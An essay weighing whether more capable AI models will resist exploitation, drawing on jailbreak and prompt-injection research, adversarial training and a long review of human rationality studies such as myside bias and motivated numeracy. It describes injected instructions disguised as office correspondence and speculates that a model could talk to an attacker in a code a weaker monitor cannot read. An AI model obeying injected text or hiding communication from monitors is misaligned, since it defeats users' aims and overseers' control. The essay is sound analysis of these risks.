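# What human evidence implies about whether more capable AI becomes harder to exploit

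## How does the argument from humans to AI run?

People can trick large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into doing things that their developers or users do not want. People disagree about whether this will still be possible when the models are much more capable. Some argue that it will be, because clever and well-informed people fall for scams and join cults. On this view, intelligence by itself seems to be a poor defence against manipulation, for AI as well as for humans.

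A case from March 2025 has most of the features the argument relies on. Troy Hunt is a security expert who runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people when their details have appeared in a data breach. In *A Sneaky Phish Just Grabbed my Mailchimp Mailing List* (2025), he describes how an email that seemed to come from his newsletter provider led him to a fake login page, where he entered his password and a one-time code. He realised what had happened within moments and changed the password, but the attacker had already copied about 16,000 subscriber records. Hunt had recognised countless similar emails before, but this time he was jet-lagged. His password manager, which fills in passwords on sites it knows, left the boxes empty, but he dismissed this warning because many legitimate companies use different web addresses for signing up and logging in. The day before, he had met Britain's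 National Cyber Security Centre to discuss how to promote passkeys, a login method that does not work on fake sites. His newsletter provider did not offer passkeys, but he writes that the attack could not have happened on the accounts where he had them.

### Terms

Capability means how well a person or model performs across many tasks, as measured by intelligence tests or by benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Exploiting a target means making it act against its own aims or instructions by choosing what it sees or hears. Robustness is how well a target keeps behaving correctly when someone tries to make it fail.

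Researchers usually measure robustness by the attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the target fails. This rate means little without the number of attempts the attacker had. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) counts a harmful request as a success for the attacker if any of up to 25 attempts gets through. If each attempt works 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 25 works is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. Two testers could therefore report 5% and 72% for the same model because one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed 25. The number of attempts is one part of the attack budget, which also includes the attacker's computing power and knowledge of the target.

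Average-case performance is performance on typical inputs, and it can be far higher than worst-case performance, which is performance on the inputs a determined attacker would pick. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI, compares the two for image recognition. The best system of the time correctly labelled 91.0% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test set. In 2022, a leading method with a mathematical guarantee against tampering could guarantee correct labels for 77.8% of them if an attacker altered each picture very slightly, and for only 54.6% if the alteration was three times as large, though still too small for a person to see. The 54.6% figure is lower than the average-case accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, which correctly labelled 62% of unaltered pictures.

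A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, and the attacker is normally the user. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes prompt injection as a form of social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving something away, and compares it to phishing emails.

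Safety training is any training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or ignore hostile instructions. Adversarial training is safety training on attacks generated against the model itself. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) describes one of the simplest versions, in which developers attack the model, add the attacks to a set of training examples, train the model further on a mixture of those and ordinary examples, and repeat the process on the updated model. Without the ordinary examples, the model loses its ability to do its original task. Developers also place separate programs around a model to monitor for harmful exchanges. These count as targeted defences too, although they leave the model unchanged.

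### The premises

Laid out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Among people, general capability gives little protection against manipulation.
2. It can even help them rationalise, that is, find good-sounding reasons for what they already want to believe or do.
3. What protects people is specific defences, such as training against a particular kind of fraud, or tools that make the fraud fail.
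4. AI systems resemble people in these respects.
5. So more capable AI will not become hard to exploit unless somebody does targeted work to make it so.

Hunt's experience that morning fits the first three premises, though one anecdote cannot establish any of them. His expertise did not protect him, and a specific tool would have. He knew enough about how companies run their login pages to find an innocent explanation for the empty password box, where someone who knew less might have stopped. But he had caught all the earlier emails, presumably because he was good at this, and he blames much of his mistake on tiredness.

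The conclusion depends on the claims that capability protects people little and that specific defences protect them well. It does not depend on the claim about rationalising, which supports the stronger conclusion that capability can make exploitation easier. The human evidence applies to models only if the resemblance in premise 4 holds.

OpenAI has more or less adopted that resemblance as a design principle. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions for its user, to a customer service worker who can hand out refunds. Some customers will succeed in lying to or threatening that worker, so the employer caps refunds and flags suspicious messages instead of relying on the worker's judgement alone. OpenAI wants similar limits around its agents. Fortune (2025) quoted the company as writing that prompt injection, like scams,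 is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Such limits are sensible engineering but weak evidence for the argument. A careful employer would cap refunds even for an unusually shrewd worker, so the cap does not show that shrewdness is useless. In its 2025 article, OpenAI says its goal is a system as safe to work with as one's most "security-savvy colleague or friend", a description many people would apply to Hunt.

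### The opposing expectation

Seeing through a trick requires the ability to recognize how things normally look, some sense of what the other party wants, and a readiness to notice when something does not fit. These abilities should improve as models become more capable in general, so resistance to manipulation should improve too, even if nobody works on it specifically. A lie also has to agree with whatever else the target knows, which becomes harder as the target knows more.

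Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the core of this position in *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use the example of trying to make an AI believe that the Earth is flat. A developer might manage this with an immature system by training it only on texts written by flat-earthers. But the way ships look on the horizon, the lengths of shadows and the orbits of the planets all conflict with that belief, and a system becomes good at prediction by noticing and investigating such discrepancies. To preserve the false belief, the developer would have to cripple the mechanisms that make the system useful. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a far-future civilisation with a deep understanding of minds could make the belief last. They find this resistance to deception worrying because they think the same reasoning implies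 that people will not be able to fool a dangerous AI into believing it is in a simulation, or easily stop it from defending its goals.

The flat-earth argument concerns lasting false beliefs, but an exploit can be over before a false belief is corrected. Hunt believed he was on the genuine site only for moments before he noticed his mistake, but that was long enough for the exploit to work. A jailbreak may not require a false belief at all, since a model could correctly identify the purpose of a request and still produce the text. So the argument is a good reason to expect capable AI to be hard to deceive permanently, but a much weaker reason to expect it to be hard to exploit.

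Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, recalls in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that people in the field once expected jailbreaks to fail on slightly smarter models, which would simply understand the situation well enough to withhold harmful information. One reason to expect this, according to Panfilov and colleagues, is that more capable models follow safety guidelines more closely and reason better about what a user intends. In a 2026 article, OpenAI says it expects a "maximally intelligent AI model" to resist social engineering better than a human worker, though it adds that this is not always feasible or worth the cost. According to the same article, smarter models have become less likely to obey bare instructions planted on a web page. Attackers then switched to messages that look like ordinary office correspondence, and one such message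 from 2025 worked in half of the tests that used a particular user request.

*AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is supposed to contain the boldest forecast on this side. Panfilov and colleagues cite it for the view that AI will become "impossible to jailbreak", and note that it offers no empirical evidence. The scenario itself is more specific. In July 2027, a publicly released model is "extremely robust to jailbreaks" while it runs on the company's servers, but an outside evaluator gets dangerous biological advice from it by training it further. In August, the company assures the US President that the jailbreaks of earlier models "have been hammered out". By 2028, in the ending where the AI race continues, a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) shows that the newest model would always refuse malicious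 requests. According to a footnote, this safety case is true.

That last passage comes close to the paraphrase, but none of the three attributes the robustness to intelligence alone, and "hammered out" sounds like deliberate work. If so, the forecast is compatible with the argument from humans, which allows for robust AI as long as somebody has worked to make it robust.

### FAR.AI's judgement in 2023

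FAR.AI's essay leaned towards the opposite view, arguing that worst-case robustness may "continue to lag behind average-case capabilities". It was published on 5 March 2023, nine days before OpenAI released GPT-4, and drew its evidence from image classifiers, the language models of the day and Go programs that beat human players but lost to purpose-built opponents. FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that someone would solve the problem before transformative AI, which usually means AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. It gave a 45% chance that someone would solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that no one ever would. Together, the last two imply an 80% chance that transformative AI will still be exploitable when it arrives.

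The bar for "solved" was deliberately low, requiring only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. A system would still pass if attackers could permanently trick it into giving them 10% more in a trade.

FAR.AI based the 20% on the hope of a new idea, or of gradual progress alongside capability. For the 45%, it expected much more money to go into defence once a large share of the world's income depends on vulnerable systems, and thought AI can by then do part of the research. It compared this with cryptography, where codebreakers kept up with codemakers for decades until ciphers appeared that had, at the time of writing, withstood years of attack. The 35% reflected the fact that better machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders. FAR.AI also argued that human-level intelligence cannot be enough for robustness, because manipulation has cost some cult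 members their possessions, their liberty and even their lives, although humans evolved among others who were trying to deceive them. It accepted, however, that a well-intentioned system might be able to repair its own weaknesses.

These odds are subjective estimates that a few researchers made in early 2023 without an explicit model. They are useful as a record of what informed people expected then, but should carry little weight against later experiments.

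### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

"Capability will not bring robustness" can mean that capability does not guarantee robustness, that it does not help, or that it hurts.

One highly capable target that someone can exploit is enough to show that capability does not guarantee robustness. Hunt is one example, and a capable cult member is another. FAR.AI drew only this conclusion from the cult example, and it leaves open whether capable people are much harder to fool than others. A researcher who wanted to show that capability does not help would have to compare many people or models, holding the attack budget and the effort spent on defence fixed, and find that robustness does not improve as capability rises. Showing that capability hurts would require finding that robustness falls in the same comparison.

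FAR.AI's essay contains versions of more than one of these. It states that capabilities "do not guarantee robustness" and that they "often do improve robustness", as when preliminary training on broad data makes image classifiers harder to fool. It also suggests that the most capable systems at any given time may be especially vulnerable, because making a system robust lowers its accuracy. The guaranteed method described earlier labelled only 84% of untouched pictures correctly, a level that undefended systems had reached four years before. These claims are consistent, but the last one is about effort, since a developer who skips the defences gets ahead on the benchmark. It does not show that capability itself makes a system easier to exploit.

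The same ambiguity affects how people describe a single set of results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of general capability, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), and the institute concludes that it has seen no strong evidence that more capable systems are more robust. Davies, presenting the competition data, says that more capable models "tend to be a bit better". Both descriptions are fair, since that R² corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, but a reader could easily take the first to mean that capability does not help, which would contradict the second. The comparison also did not hold defensive effort fixed, and the institute thinks that effort matters most. Its experts needed 10 minutes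 to jailbreak one leading system and more than 7 hours for another released six months later, after several companies had added layers of defence.

The premise about rationalising would support the claim that greater capability makes a system easier to exploit, but for models that claim remains mostly conjecture in these sources. Gleave suggests that jailbreaks which socially engineer a model might get worse as models become more capable, because the models pick up more of the accidental patterns in their training data. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a more capable model could communicate with an attacker in a language or code that a weaker monitoring program cannot read.

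The lag in FAR.AI's thesis is also different, because robustness can rise with capability and still fall further behind it. The argument from humans requires only this lag, so it could still hold if capability improves robustness somewhat. It would fail if robustness, with no extra effort on defence, rose fast enough that attackers could no longer exploit capable models.

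## Does intelligence make people think more rationally?

The premise that general capability gives people little protection rests largely on work by Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, and his colleagues. They tested whether people who do well on intelligence tests also reason well when a wrong answer is tempting. Nobody was trying to manipulate the participants, so the results concern how people mislead themselves rather than how easily others can exploit them. But people who weigh evidence badly on their own will probably also do so when someone is trying to manipulate them.

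### Ability and disposition

Stanovich calls people rational if their actions serve their goals and their beliefs fit the evidence. Stanovich and Toplak (2023) argue in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* that rationality depends on both ability and thinking dispositions. Ability includes working memory, mental speed and efficient recall of knowledge. Thinking dispositions are habits, such as collecting information before making up one's mind or matching one's confidence to the evidence.

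Intelligence tests mainly measure ability, because people taking them already know that they should think hard. The questions also rarely have a wrong answer that feels right. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) includes a problem in which people look for the odd one out among NLIK, PLIK, QLIK, THIK and VLIK. The answer is THIK, the only one without an L, and none of the others is especially tempting.

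*What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) discusses a different kind of puzzle. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 pence, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the two together £1.20. The right answer is 5 pence. Shane Frederick, who designed the test that contains the puzzle, found that many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard answered 10 pence, even though they can do the arithmetic.

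Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test should therefore show who checks their first answer. Toplak, West and Stanovich, in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, found that it predicted performance on tests of bias even after controlling for intelligence. But the reflection test also tests arithmetic. Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić (2020), in *A reflection on cognitive reflection*, found that largely the same traits explain scores on this test and on an ordinary numeracy test without tempting wrong answers. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) reports a correlation of .62 between the reflection test and intelligence. So the test separates the disposition to check answers from ability less cleanly than the bat-and-ball example suggests.

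Questionnaires about open-mindedness and reflection are an alternative, but they can add little. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which such dispositions explained only a further 3% of the variation in rationality after the researchers accounted for scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test.

### Myside bias

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments more favourably when they support what one already believes. It provides the best support for the view that intelligence does not make people think more rationally, because several studies found no correlation between intelligence and myside bias. A manipulator can also exploit this bias by choosing a message that agrees with the target's opinions.

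*Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reports an experiment in which one group read that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash, and that the US Department of Transportation might recommend a ban. Of this group, 78.4% supported a ban and 73.7% thought the car should not be allowed on US streets like other cars. A second group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car for which the figure was real, and were told that Germany was considering a ban. Only 51.4% of them supported the ban, and 39.2% wanted the car kept off German streets. Participants above the sample's median intelligence were just as biased as those below it.

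The gap of 27 percentage points may overstate the bias, because the two versions differed in more than nationality. The German car was unnamed, while the Explorer was a familiar model. Some participants may also have hesitated to tell another country what to ban. This matters less for the comparison by intelligence, because people of higher and lower ability read the same two versions.

Another study covered 15 issues on which people's habits or loyalties gave them a stake. For example, smokers were less likely than others to acknowledge the harm of second-hand smoke, and George W. Bush voters were more likely than John Kerry voters to think that the invasion of Iraq had made Americans safer from terrorists. The researchers split a large number of students into two equal groups by ability and reported that the bias was not smaller in the more able group on any of the issues. They probably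 mean that no such difference was statistically significant, because chance alone should have made the bias slightly smaller in that group on about half of the issues.

Experiments in which people wrote arguments had similar results. Toplak and Stanovich asked 112 undergraduates to argue both for and against their own position on three issues. The students wrote more arguments for their own side on each issue, and the imbalance did not vary with cognitive ability. In other studies, Paul Klaczynski and colleagues gave people flawed experiments to criticise. Participants with greater verbal ability wrote better criticisms whether or not they liked the conclusion, but they were harsher on conclusions they disliked to the same degree as other participants.

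These null results could partly reflect poor measurement. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed 108 studies of individual differences in bias. The studies that measured myside bias used only single-question tasks, so the reliability of those measures (how consistently they rank people) is unknown. Low reliability shrinks the observed correlation, which is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation is .40, and the reliability is .80 for the intelligence test but only .30 for the bias measure. Researchers would then observe a correlation of about .40 × √(.80 × .30), or .20, which they could easily miss in a small sample.

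Some evidence points the other way. *Rational thinking, actively open-minded thinking, and myside bias*, a Macedonian thesis on 128 adults, reports less myside bias among more intelligent participants. Knowledge may also help. In *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* (2026), students who knew more about the topic divided their attention more evenly between the two sides while reading, and then produced a more balanced set of arguments.

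### Why ability helps on some tasks and not on others

Intelligence does predict unbiased reasoning on some tasks, and Stanovich and colleagues attribute the difference between these tasks and others to the instructions. In one task, people are instructed to suppose that the premises are true, even if they seem false. They read that all things that are smoked are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, then decide whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. It does, although the conclusion is false. More intelligent people do better on tasks of this kind.

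In another task, people read that a year of university costs $12,000, of which students pay about $3,500 and taxpayers pay the rest. They then write arguments for and against making students pay the full cost. Nobody tells them to set their own opinion aside or that a one-sided list will count as bias. On this task, ability does not predict how biased people are.

To avoid bias in either task, a person has to notice that their opinion could interfere and then keep it out of their reasoning. Stanovich calls the second step decoupling. It takes mental capacity, which abler people have more of. In the cigarette task, the instructions make everyone aware of the problem, so the remaining differences between people depend largely on capacity. In the university task, abler people are no more likely than others to notice the problem, so their extra capacity goes unused. People rarely get such instructions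 outside courtrooms, as Stanovich and colleagues point out, and a manipulator has every reason not to give them.

These two tasks also differ in that one has a correct answer and the other concerns a political opinion. The conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, allows a closer comparison because researchers have tested it in two formats. In the classic example, people read about Linda, who sounds like a feminist activist, and rate her as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. When Burgoyne and colleagues showed people both statements together, those with higher scores on a standard reasoning test made the mistake less often (a correlation of .39). But Stanovich and West report that the fallacy is largely independent of intelligence when each person judges only one statement and researchers compare the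 groups. This fits the explanation, since seeing both statements gives people a hint about what to compare.

Other results fit less well. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) tested six biases in 404 adults, each of whom again saw only one version of each problem. More able people were just as prone to the conjunction fallacy, but less prone to anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences an estimate, and to outcome bias, where people judge a decision by how it turned out. Participants weren't warned about either bias, so more able people seem to avoid some biases without a prompt.

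Open-minded people generally do not show less myside bias, although the explanation suggests they should, because they should be more likely to notice their opinions interfering. According to Stanovich and Toplak, questionnaires on open-mindedness predict performance on most tests of bias, often even after allowing for ability, but not myside bias. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025) even found more myside bias among open-minded people, though the link was no longer significant after controlling for political party. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* (2024) describes the wider evidence on analytic thinking and one-sided reasoning as contradictory, and *Metareasoning* (2025) treats the failure of open-mindedness to predict myside bias as an unsolved puzzle.

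The questionnaires may be part of the problem. Stanovich and Toplak suspect that people who say they would revise a belief are often thinking of a trivial one, such as which supermarket has the better deli counter. The same people might be much less willing to reconsider how they voted.

### The bias blind spot

People tend to think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich gave people short descriptions of biases and asked how prone they and the average person were to each. As Mandel and colleagues recount, the blind spot appeared for every bias and was larger in people with higher SAT scores and more reflective habits. These people were generally no less biased when the researchers tested them, so their greater confidence was not justified.

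West, Meserve and Stanovich wrote that most biases are weaker in more able people and presented the blind spot as an exception. A New Yorker article, "Why smart people are stupid", took their study to mean that clever people are more prone to bias. *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, corrects this misreading.

The SAT scores in the 2012 study were self-reported, so Mandel and colleagues gave people an ability test in two experiments, one with 653 adults and the other with 404. The correlation between ability and the blind spot was .20 in both, and ability accounted for about 4% of the variation. An earlier study by Irene Scopelliti and colleagues had found no link with verbal SAT scores and a small link in the opposite direction with mathematics scores.

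Both correlations are .20, but they reflect different patterns of ratings. In the first experiment, more able participants rated themselves as less biased than other participants rated themselves, but rated the average person about the same. In the second, their self-ratings were about the same as other participants', but they rated the average person as more biased.

The blind spot may also come partly from how researchers ask about it. They tell participants that people show a certain bias and then ask whether the average person shows it, so a high rating may repeat what participants have just read. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated the average person above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 50% who rated themselves above it. In a 2002 study, people rated one of their parents as about as unbiased as themselves, although they rated the average American as more biased.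 The evidence that intelligence enlarges the blind spot is therefore weak, but there is also little evidence that intelligence removes it.

### The overall link between rationality and intelligence

Stanovich and West report correlations of roughly .20 to .35 between intelligence and many tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Each test is a noisy measure, so these figures understate the link. Burgoyne and colleagues reduced this problem by giving 331 people several tests of rationality and several of intelligence, then estimating what the tests of each kind had in common. Measured this way, rationality and general intelligence correlated at .54, so they share about 29% of their variation. The rationality tests still had something in common after the researchers accounted for general intelligence.

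This is strong evidence against the claim that intelligence is irrelevant to rational thought, and other work also contradicts that claim. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a correlation of .695 between a short ability test and the 20-part rationality test that Stanovich's own group later developed. But the tests in Burgoyne and colleagues' own study did not include myside bias, and reasoning about probabilities was most of what those tests had in common.

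A correlation also shows only that more able people do better than others, and everyone may still do badly. In one test, people had to choose which two cards to turn over to check a rule, and they solved fewer than one of ten problems on average. On seven problems like the one about Linda, where people chose between two statements, they averaged 2.3 correct answers, compared with the 3.5 expected from guessing.

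The researchers left out a fourth test, on interpreting medical results, because people who did better on the other tests did worse on it. In an example of such a problem from Stanovich and West, a virus affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. A person who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of having the virus, because about 50 healthy people will test positive for every infected one. The most common answer is 95%, which is much further from the truth than a blind guess of 50%. One possible explanation for the worse results is that more able people work from the medical test's accuracy instead of guessing.

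*When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* (2023) found that more reflective people made smaller errors on problems about base rates (how common something is to begin with), but those errors were more consistently in one direction. Less reflective people erred in both directions, so their errors nearly cancelled out on average. This could matter for manipulation because consistent mistakes are easier to anticipate.

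It is still unclear whether rationality is a single trait. *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, by Erceg, Galić and Bubić, found one weak common factor in each of two studies. Numeracy and open-mindedness together explained 61% of it in one study and 75% in the other. Berthet and de Gardelle note that some earlier studies support a single factor and others support several. If the biases have little in common, researchers have to test separately whether intelligence helps with each one.

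### Which biases does ability reduce?

| Bias | Link with ability |
|---|---|
| Belief bias (accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable) | Weaker in abler people, according to both Stanovich and West (2008) and Mandel and colleagues |
| Denominator neglect (looking at the number of winning cases but not the total) | Weaker in abler people |
| Probability matching (betting on red 70% of the time because red comes up 70% of the time, when always betting on red would win more often) | Weaker in abler people |
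| Conjunction fallacy | Weaker in abler people when they see both statements, but no clear link otherwise |
| Anchoring and outcome bias | Disputed |
| Framing effects (choosing differently when the same options are worded differently) and the sunk-cost effect (continuing because of what one has already spent) | No link found |
| Myside bias | Little or no link in most studies, with at least one contrary result |
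| Bias blind spot | No link, or slightly larger in abler people |

Several of the "no link" results come from Stanovich and West (2008), *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, which combined seven studies. The results for framing and sunk costs may be less solid than others, because Berthet and de Gardelle found that tests of these biases often have low reliability, which could hide a real link. Stanovich and West cite the 2008 paper as showing that outcome bias is independent of intelligence, whereas Mandel and colleagues cite it as showing a link.

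The samples are a further limitation, especially for myside bias. Most studies of that bias used university students, who differ less in ability than the general population, and this makes correlations look smaller. Stanovich and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that several correlations were zero, not just low, which is surprising even among students. The two more recent studies used broader samples: about half of Burgoyne's participants had never been to college, and Mandel and colleagues recruited adults aged 18 to 60 online. Both found that ability reduced some biases, but neither tested myside bias. The evidence that ability does little to reduce myside bias among university students is fairly good, but a moderate effect in the wider population remains possible.

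## Do better reasoners rationalise more?

The second premise of the argument from humans is that ability can help people rationalise, so the best reasoners may be the most biased on questions they care about. This goes further than the claim that abler people are about as prone to myside bias as everyone else.

Much of the evidence concerns motivated numeracy, the claim that people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively to reach the conclusion their group prefers. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), with an experiment on gun control that many other researchers have since tried to repeat.

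### The gun-control table

Participants read that a city government was deciding whether to ban people from carrying concealed handguns in public. They then saw the results of a fictional study that compared cities with and without such a ban and counted how many had more or less crime a year later. One version had these numbers, though participants did not see the last column:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
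|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 223 / 298 = 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 107 / 128 = 84% |

The question was whether cities with a ban were more likely to have an increase or a decrease in crime than cities without one. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without, so the correct comparison favours the ban. Two shortcuts are tempting but misleading. The first is to compare the 223 cities with a ban where crime rose with the 75 where it fell, which ignores that crime also rose in most cities without a ban. The second is to compare those 223 cities with the 107 cities without a ban where crime rose, which ignores that the study included more than twice as many cities with a ban.

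Kahan and his co-authors chose the numbers so that both shortcuts led to the wrong answer. For some participants, they swapped the column headings so that the same numbers counted against the ban. Two other versions presented the numbers as results for a new skin cream's effect on rashes, a topic on which Democrats and Republicans have no reason to disagree. Each participant saw only one of the four versions.

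Kahan and colleagues report that 59% of their 1,111 participants, all US adults, chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. Participants also took a nine-question numeracy test. On the skin-cream problem, more numerate people did better regardless of their politics, and 75% of those in roughly the top tenth for numeracy answered correctly. On the gun problem, only 57% of people in that top tenth did.

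People were more likely to find the right answer if it suited their politics. Among those who had answered three numeracy questions correctly, partisans who would welcome the right answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than partisans who would not. The gap was 45 points among those who had answered seven correctly. The more numerate group was therefore more polarised, by 20 points with a margin of error of 16.

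Greater skill did not make anyone less accurate. When the right answer suited their side, highly numerate Republicans did 21 points better than less numerate ones, and highly numerate Democrats did 32 points better. When it did not, the advantages were only 3 and 11 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The extra polarisation therefore came from numerate people getting more of the welcome answers right. A manipulator who showed them misleading figures that flattered their side would have fooled them about as often as less numerate people. Even at face value, the experiment is better evidence that skill fails to protect people than that it makes them easier to exploit.

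### Why skill might increase polarisation

Kahan and colleagues argue that it can be rational for people to believe what their group believes. One citizen's mistake about gun control has almost no effect on the law or the crime rate, but someone who disagrees with friends and colleagues can lose their trust, or even lose work. On this account, people start with an easy shortcut and stop if they like the answer. If they dislike it, they look harder, but only the numerate can find the right comparison.

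*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) objects that this mechanism involves people being motivated to reason, which is not the same as motivated reasoning. The objection seems right about the calculation itself, since people who look harder and compare the percentages are reasoning correctly. But they are biased in when they bother to check. This resembles Stanovich's explanation of myside bias, in which more able people have spare capacity but often do not notice that they need it.

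There is also evidence against the mechanism itself. McKenna and Dunning (2024), in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, ran three studies with 2,799 people in total, again using data about gun control. In the two studies that examined numeracy and effort, participants were more often right when the data suited their politics, but this bias was unrelated to numeracy or effort. More numerate people were more accurate overall. McKenna and Dunning also looked at participants' reasons and found that a welcome answer led people to the right conclusion more often, but not to valid statistical arguments.

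This could explain why skill does not enlarge the bias. Anyone can find a convenient but invalid reason, so being good at statistics gives no special advantage. McKenna and Dunning call this "expressive rationalization". They also found that general training in statistics did not reduce the bias.

### The replications

Researchers disagree about how often the original result has held up. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) lists four successful replications. Kahan and Peters found the effect again when they repeated their own experiment with 1,596 people. Washburn and Skitka found it on several issues, including health care and same-sex marriage, and Khanna and Sood found it in three studies about firearms. Nurse and Grant found it among 504 Australians who judged data about climate change.

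In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count only the Australian study as an independent success, alongside six failures and three mixed results. Their list omits the studies by Washburn and Skitka and by Khanna and Sood, so it probably makes the record look somewhat worse than it is.

Researchers disagree partly about what the motivated numeracy effect is. Connor and colleagues write that they "reproduce the motivated numeracy effect" in Europe, but Stagnaro and colleagues list that study as a failed replication. Its 746 participants, most of them British, judged data about either the skin cream or whether a stricter entry policy for immigrants reduced radicalisation. The result that Connor and colleagues say they reproduced is that answers to the immigration problem followed people's political outlook. They did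 not find that more numerate people were more polarised, which is the result that would support the premise that better reasoners rationalise more.

Their study was not a strong test of that part. They had planned to recruit 1,600 people but could not afford to. Participants also answered an average of 5.4 of the seven numeracy questions correctly, which left little room to distinguish the very numerate from the fairly numerate.

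Kahan and Peters have defended the original finding on similar grounds. They argue that a fair test needs a large sample that represents the US public, and that replications may have failed because they used small samples of people who were easy to recruit. This is a good objection to at least one study, Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), which reported a failure to replicate the effect. The psychologist Mark Brandt points out in *Key Insight*, a 2017 guest post on Kahan's website, that its sample was 66 students, of whom 1% were conservative. Each student solved several problems, which helps researchers compare the problems but does little to help them compare numerate with less numerate people, or conservatives with liberals.

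Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to answer this objection. They used AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits a random sample of US households, and an author of the original study confirmed that the panel was representative enough. They published their plan in advance. They had 2,355 participants, about twice as many as the original study. Each participant saw the original numbers applied to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

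Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Numeracy did not change this gap, because it improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics (coefficients of .111 and .110).

The larger sample does not fully settle the question for gun control. Each person saw only one topic, so only about 470 people can have seen the gun problem, compared with about 555 in the original experiment. The gun-control result leaned in the opposite direction from the original. The less numerate half were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, while the difference for the more numerate half was 2 points and not statistically significant. The test of whether numeracy changed the bias was also not significant (p = .089). Only taxation showed a pattern like the original, and that was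 not significant either. The study is therefore strong evidence against a general effect, but it cannot exclude a modest one on a particular topic.

Other large studies also give the claim little support. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) had mixed results with 3,000 participants and found no general tendency for numeracy to increase the effect of ideology. In Britain, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel, 2024) studied 556 people and then another 1,198. Each person judged two fictional studies, one in which stricter regulation reduced carbon emissions and one in which it increased them. People's judgements leaned towards their existing opinion of regulation, and this bias was unrelated to numeracy. More numerate people were better at noticing that the two studies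 had opposite results.

The bias appears regularly across these experiments, and numerical skill often does not remove it. The claim that skill amplifies the bias rests mainly on the original experiment and a few follow-ups, and the largest later tests do not support it.

### Group loyalty or prior beliefs?

Where numerate people are more polarised, the cause may be their prior beliefs about the topic rather than loyalty to a group. Stagnaro and colleagues describe this account, in which abler people rely more on those beliefs. Suppose a numerate conservative has read several reports that gun bans do not work. This person may doubt a table that favours a ban because it conflicts with those reports, without caring what other conservatives think. Democrats and Republicans differ in both their loyalties and their prior beliefs, so an experiment that records only political outlook cannot separate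 the effects of the two.

Examining a surprising result more strictly than an expected one is a mistake in the experiment, where the question is only what the data show, but it is often sensible outside the laboratory. The two accounts also suggest different weaknesses. A manipulator who exploits group loyalty has to make a message look like the position of the target's side, while one who exploits prior beliefs can use any topic on which the target already has an opinion, political or not.

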